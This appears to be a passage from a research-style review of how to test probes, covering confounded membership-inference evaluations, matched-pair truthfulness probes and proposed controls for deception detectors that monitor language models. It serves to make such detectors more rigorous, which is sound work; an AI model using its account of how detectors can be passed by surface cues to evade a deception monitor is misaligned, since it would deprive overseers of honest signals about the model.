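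*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows this danger in a different kind of probe, which tries to tell whether a model saw a text in training. Researchers often test these probes on older texts that the model saw and newer texts that it can't have seen. The two groups also differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate them well without using the model at all.

One of these probes scored 69.8 on such a test, where guessing scores 50. It scored only 54.0 and 51.9 when researchers trained models on part of a dataset and used the rest for comparison. The tests also used different models and different amounts of exposure to the data, so the closer match between training and comparison data may not explain the whole drop.

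Braun tried to correct statistically for differences between the texts, using the Pythia family of language models. The correction was so noisy that the only significant result (p = 0.0075) was no longer significant once Braun accounted for the noise (p = 0.0745). Preventing the difference is therefore safer than adjusting for it later. Braun prefers to put a randomly chosen half of the items in the training data and leave the other half out. The next best options are a test set built to match the original, such as GSM1k, and a held-out part of the same collection.

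Clymer and colleagues tested two methods that use a similar control when training a truthfulness probe. Both methods add "yes" or "no" to the same question, so the two examples in each pair have almost the same topic, length and style. The methods gained 4% and 9% on the GENIES benchmark, less than the 12% for mass mean shift. The weaker one classified only 53% of examples correctly even without a shift, so its low score isn't evidence that it fails to generalise. Matched pairs remove some misleading cues, but they don't guarantee that a probe will detect truthfulness.

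None of these experiments tested a deception detector on a model that was trying to deceive, so they don't show that any particular detector relies on length or topic. They do suggest that a controlled test should use honest and deceptive examples that cover the same topics at the same lengths, and that a classifier given only the text should do no better than chance at telling them apart. If it does better, a detector could pass the test without detecting anything about the model's internal state.

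Two further controls address cues that are harder to spot. If the deceptive examples come from prompts that tell the model to lie, the probe may detect the instruction, so the test should include prompts that mention lying but ask for an honest answer. A probe may also detect falsehood instead of deception, because most lies are false. To separate the two, the test can include honest mistakes, where the model gives a wrong answer that it would also give when asked to be truthful. If the probe flags these as often as lies, it is detecting wrong answers.
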